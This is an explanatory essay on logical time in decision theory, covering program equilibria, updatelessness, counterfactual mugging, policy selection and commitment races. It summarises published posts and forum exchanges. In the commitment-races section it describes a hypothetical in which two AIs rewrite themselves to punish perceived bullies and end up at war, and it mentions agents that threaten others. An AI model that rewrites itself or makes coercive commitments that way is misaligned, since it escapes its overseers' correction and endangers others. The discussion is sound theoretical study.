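The commenter migueltorrescosta asked why players couldn't learn a single game by repeating it without remembering earlier rounds. They would update their estimates of how likely each move is, but their strategies could not refer to particular past games. Demski replied that a player with no memory can't learn, and that if the learning method itself carries information forward, a better method will use that information strategically. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, a learner could keep going straight to see if the other learns to swerve. Banning history-dependent strategies then achieves little, because players can still act strategically through the learning method. The commenter dranorter had some sympathy with the proposal, since an agent could calculate what its opponent will do while refusing to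 look at parts of the answer. Memory could then be imperfect in a different way at each step, and the sequence of rounds would become "a huge mess", which dranorter thought looked more like logical time.

A harder problem is that the two players may imagine different rounds. In Demski's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, Paul Ekman can judge the traveller's promise because he has seen many similar people, and a logically early fact connects their faces to their behaviour. In dranorter's variant, if the traveller and Ekman had the same logical clock and knew it, she could easily show that she had learned from her logically earlier selves by mentioning a small detail of an earlier round. But Ekman may have imagined different rounds, and dranorter points out that agents may be unable to agree on one imaginary history, or may have no incentive to.

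*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) gives a partial answer with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one cooperates without simulating, and each earlier simulation then copies that cooperation. This is tit-for-tat carried out in simulation. An opponent gains 2 each time it defects but loses 3 whenever the simulation also shows a defection, so it cannot gain by defecting slightly more often if 1 − ε is at least 2/3, which is the same patience that tit-for-tat requires in a repeated game.

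These programs toss their own coins, so they have no shared clock. They don't need to reason in the same way either. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Simple cooperation between two players can therefore work even when they imagine different histories.

A common clock matters more in complicated games. Suppose player 1 in a three-player game must punish whichever of the others defects first. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have started it, or may be punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program reads its time step from the sequence,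 then simulates everyone at earlier steps by removing numbers from the front. All the programs therefore respond to the same history, and they can sustain every outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit her to. Cooper and colleagues also find programs that solve a three-player game of this kind without shared randomness, but they prove that simulation without it cannot achieve everything the folk theorem allows.

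### Later use of the idea

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* doesn't cite Demski, but it also orders decisions by the flow of information rather than by clock time. Two decisions can be independent, one can depend on the other, or each can depend on the other, as with two FairBots. Demski replaces this loop with a series of rounds, while the post keeps it and analyzes which loops are stable. In a reply to a comment, its author expected a strong correspondence between the two approaches, at least for programs that respond only to each other's predicted outputs.

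A follow-up applies the idea to a pair of games, only one of which is played. Alice and Bob each write a program, and then a coin flip decides which game the programs play. After heads, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can pay $100 to give the other $200, and neither can read the other's code. After tails, they divide $1,000 and can read each other's code. Alice's program pays after heads. After tails, it insists on $500 if Bob's program would have paid after heads, and on $700 if not. Alice averages $300 either way, but Bob averages $300 if his program pays after heads and only $250 if it doesn't. The heads game thus works as an earlier round of the tails game, even though it isn't played when the coin lands tails.

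Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, has taken up Demski's thesis and considers it more powerful than she first realised. One reason to study repeated games is that they let an agent learn dependences it might otherwise deny. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, almost any reasonable learning algorithm ends up taking one box because doing so consistently pays more. Kosoy's 2023 research plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes agents that can run programs and learn from their outputs, as well as act in the outside world. The plan says only that the growing amount of computation available to such an agent is "possibly related" to logical time. In a later comment, Kosoy says that computing resources play the role of logical time in this framework, and that conclusions about repeated games therefore carry over to games played once.

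Kosoy also claims progress on the folk theorem's problem. Under certain assumptions, her agents in repeated games learn to reach outcomes that no player could improve on without making another worse off. This would rule out mutual defection, though she had not yet written out a full proof. The agents seem to reach these outcomes by trial and error, without learning how the other player thinks. Kosoy has only vague ideas about the harder case, in which an agent meets each opponent once, can read its code, and has to learn what such code means from experience with many other agents.

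## Updatelessness and the race to commit first

Agents that learn from imagined rounds of a game move later in logical time as they think. An updateless agent instead tries to act from an earlier point, following the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows, even when that policy now looks like a mistake.

The usual example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega tells you that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would pay in the even case.

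Before you know the digit, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know it, paying just costs you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. With a coin, you can say it might have landed the other way, whereas the digit was always going to be 8. Nesov thinks this difference shouldn't matter, because in both cases you couldn't rule out the alternative when you were choosing a policy.

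You might try to win the prize without ever actually paying, by using a program that computes the digit itself and pays only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the program keeps its $100. If the digit is odd and Omega simply runs the program, the program pays in the simulation and wins $10,000. But Nesov's Omega has to find out what the program would do if the digit were even, so it replaces the result of the calculation in the code with "even" and finds that the program does not pay.

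A commenter asked how Omega could do this with a simpler fact, such as 0 being even, and argued that the answer would depend on the details of Omega's code. Omega can avoid this problem by considering only what you would do if someone told you that the digit was even. It can then run your program with that report as input, whether or not the report is true.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi and writes a program to play the game for it. The program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI would write a program that pays, for the same reason that it would accept a bet on the digit that wins $10,000 or loses $100. The uncomfortable conclusion is that an AI that wants to agree with its earlier plans seems to have to keep paying even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

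### Handing control to a smarter self

Garrabrant argued in 2017 that updatelessness is easy for observations and hard for logical facts. In the simple models where we can define it, the agent starts out knowing all of mathematics and learns only by observing. It can therefore plan in advance what to do after every possible observation, and its later selves follow the plan. An agent that learns by thinking can't do this, because its early self is too weak to plan for every calculation that its later selves might make. It has to choose a complicated program for them to run, which hands control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compared this to people trying to keep control of an AI more capable than they are.

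Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a compromise. If the agent can spend n steps of computation on a decision, it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the inductor's early probabilities to estimate what each of a set of policies would earn, and picks the best. A policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and outputs an action.
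3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps, gives the results to the policy, and takes the action that the policy outputs.

The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random, to learn about policies it would otherwise never try. The set of policies has to grow slowly with n. If it grew quickly, most estimates would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one whose value the inductor had overestimated.

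Suppose n is a million, f(n) is a thousand, and the digit in counterfactual mugging takes 100,000 steps to compute. After a thousand steps the inductor assigns a probability of about one half to the digit being even, so the agent picks a policy of paying. By the end it knows that the digit is even, and it pays. If the digit had taken only 500 steps to compute, the agent would have known it when choosing the policy, and would have refused to pay.

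Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent works out its predictor's forecast and then takes both boxes. A predictor that runs an inductor for more than f(n) steps but fewer than n can work out which policy the agent picked, although the agent will know more by the time it acts. The policy comes first in logical time, then the forecast, then the action. Demski's later attempt to break the loop between agent and predictor needed this separation between the agent's general pattern of behaviour and its particular action.

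The agent picks its policy before it knows the forecast, and it can see that a policy of taking one box leads to a full box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the best policy takes both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor puts in money in proportion to its confidence, the best policy always takes one box.

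### When to choose the policy

The agent has to run the inductor long enough to get sensible probabilities, but stop before it learns the facts its policy should ignore. Demski knew of no principled way to find this point and called the method "just a dirty trick". A slower-growing f(n) makes the agent updateless about more facts, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies, because logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early probabilities. A commenter suggested using an even shorter run, of f(f(n)) steps, to decide how to use the run of f(n) steps, but the shorter run then has the same difficulty.

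Two participants in another forum discussion discussed the same problem without mathematics. One described updateless choice as the power to travel back in logical time and ask what you would have committed to if you had thought about the situation before it arose, but with your current intelligence. The other asked which parts of your mind you should take with you. If you keep the knowledge that people are likely to threaten you, you may decide to give in, and people will bully you. But if you leave too much behind, you will make commitments that look stupid in retrospect.

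Some problems defeat policy selection whatever f is. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random experiments, but not if the agent crosses on purpose. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would never cross on purpose, so any crossing would be an experiment and the bridge would blow up. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, the same result that lets two FairBots cooperate, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays away. Demski only sketched this proof. A smaller f(n) delays the agent in finding it, but the agent eventually does as long as f(n) keeps growing.

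### Chicken and moving first

So far, being earlier has helped an agent deal with predictors. It can also help against rivals, as in the driving game Chicken. Your payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You go straight | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

If you throw your steering wheel out of the window and the other driver sees it, her best reply is to swerve, and you get 4. You can get the same result in logical time without throwing anything, if she can work out that you will go straight whatever she does.

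Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the order of decisions in forum comments in August 2009, nine years before Demski's post on logical time. Dai suggested that the "logical order of decisions" depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but not vice versa, B moves first, because B can treat A's choice as a response to its own, while A has to take B's choice as given. An agent could therefore benefit from having less computing power.

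Yudkowsky argued that since both players want to move "logically first", probably neither will, and no fixed logical order settles the game. He also thought that extra computing power should never harm a rational agent, which can always use less of it. Dai replied that the agent's opponent might decide to use less too, or might not trust the agent to do so. Going first isn't always better. Another commenter pointed out that in war you want to know the enemy's plan before choosing your own, and Dai gave rock-paper-scissors as another example.

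In 2019 Demski argued that two updateless agents would race each other. An updateless agent has an advantage over one that responds to what it learns, because it settles its policy earlier in logical time. Two updateless agents have to settle their policies at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each can try to get ahead by deciding sooner, with less information. The decision is also harder, since a whole policy is more complicated than a single action, and there is less time to make it.

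This conflicts with Demski's account of cooperation in one-off games, where agents learn about each other from logically earlier games. An agent that ignores what it learns by thinking can't do that. He still favoured updatelessness about observations, but was uncomfortable treating observations and logical facts so differently.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the race among any agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, who make threats whenever these are likely to work, and cowards, who give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have done.

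Each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline, and at any point it yields to the commitments it has learned of so far. Who commits first therefore depends on these timelines rather than on the clock. An agent built a century after another could still move first if the older agent predicts its commitment before making one of its own.

The agents would all do better if everyone thought longer before committing. Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two AIs meet many years later, they go to war.

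The two standards can differ by a lot. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide, but B has no use for more than $60. The Nash solution gives each of them $50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $62.50 and B $37.50. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, each sees the other as a bully, even though both use a reasonable standard of fairness.

### Can more capable agents avoid the race?

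Some people expect superintelligent agents to solve the problem by being updateless. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on a formal theory of logical updatelessness, argued against this in 2024. Learning about others helps an agent respond well, but it also lets them influence what the agent does. Even guessing what another agent will do counts as learning about it. An agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Soto and Demski's theory, which used logical inductors, left open exactly what an agent should update on.

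In Chicken, whether to commit early depends on your initial beliefs. Suppose drivers who haven't committed will swerve, and you think there is a probability *q* that the other driver has already committed to going straight. Committing without looking is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, and waiting to find out is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Committing is better if *q* is below 1/12. If both drivers think *q* is 5%, both will commit and crash.

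Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. It responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted, so learning shouldn't hurt it unless someone punishes it specifically for knowing. Soto agreed with this description but thought the problem remained, because the past self has to decide in advance which facts its later actions may depend on, and agents with different initial beliefs will decide differently. Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would be enough, since a system that improves at Go finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

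Another commenter preferred agents that are updateless about observations but not about computations. Such agents would never have reason to avoid thinking, and would lose out only in cases like the mugging with a digit of pi, which the commenter expected to be rare. Soto thought that bargaining could produce equivalent cases, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they think.

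A third proposal was to go straight against a committed driver often enough that she gains nothing by committing. With the payoffs above, one time in 14 is enough, because she then averages 3, the same as if you had both swerved. This policy lowers your own average against her from 1 to about 0.2, and it deters her only if she considers it before she commits. Soto objected that she might punish anyone whose idea of fairness was too different from hers.

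*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that agents don't need to hurry. An agent has to commit before it simulates the other side, but it can delay the simulation and think carefully first. It can then make a claim that is likely to be compatible with the other side's, and include a limited punishment in case it isn't.

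In the post's example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. They end up with 47% each, so a small overlap between their claims does little damage. A large overlap does much more. If both claimed 60% under the same kind of rule, they would end up with 20% each.

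Four days later, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" involving agents that make themselves impossible to negotiate with, like a rock with an ultimatum attached. You could promise to yield only to rocks that committed before realising you would make this promise. That would avoid fights with them without encouraging them, since they didn't know about the promise. But agents would then benefit from committing without thinking, and the race would start again. The author still thought the punishment rule could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

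A commenter had defended refusing all such ultimatums, arguing that this punishes the earlier decision to become a rock and makes such decisions rarer. As with the driver in Chicken, this works only if your refusal can influence an agent that commits before thinking much about you. The author came to think it might, if your decision rests on reasoning simple enough for even a less complex agent to imagine.

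### How far the term has spread

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Wei Dai, 2023) lists seven unsolved puzzles raised by updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai originated. One is that the commitment races problem "extends into logical time". Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven and called most of them wide open. The list mentions logical time only in passing, but Kosoy applied the concept in the comments. Two identical agents playing Chicken need some way to decide who swerves, and Kosoy suggested that in a one-off game they could use whether logical time is odd or even, like a shared coin toss. This would require them to have the same logical clock.

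Kosoy also described agents that start with high demands and gradually lower them. She compared them to a program that searches for proofs in stronger and stronger logics, with the strength of the logic serving as logical time. In Chicken, the agent that lowers its demands more slowly is more likely to get to go straight, so being stubborn still helps. Dai was interested but still considered most of the puzzles far from solved.

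A commenter in the 2024 discussion raised a more basic objection, arguing that updateless agents cannot race because each is only discovering what its decision was always going to be. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result in advance, so one can still go first in logical time, though it will have thought less about its strategy.

Other uses depend less on the idea. In a 2026 discussion of acausal trade (deals between agents that can't communicate), a commenter imagined a contract whose consequences nobody would know until everyone had signed it in logical time, but didn't say how to order the signatures. The 2025 post on superintelligence never mentions logical time, but its deadline for committing is the moment when one agent simulates another, which is a point in logical time.

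The idea of a commitment race has spread without the term "logical time". Kokotajlo's post explains the order of moves using subjective timelines, and later work still links to it, including a 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems. Kokotajlo did use the term in a comment about the folk theorem. He suggested that a player who is "earlier in logical time" and makes a credible commitment can choose whichever of the many stable outcomes suits it best.
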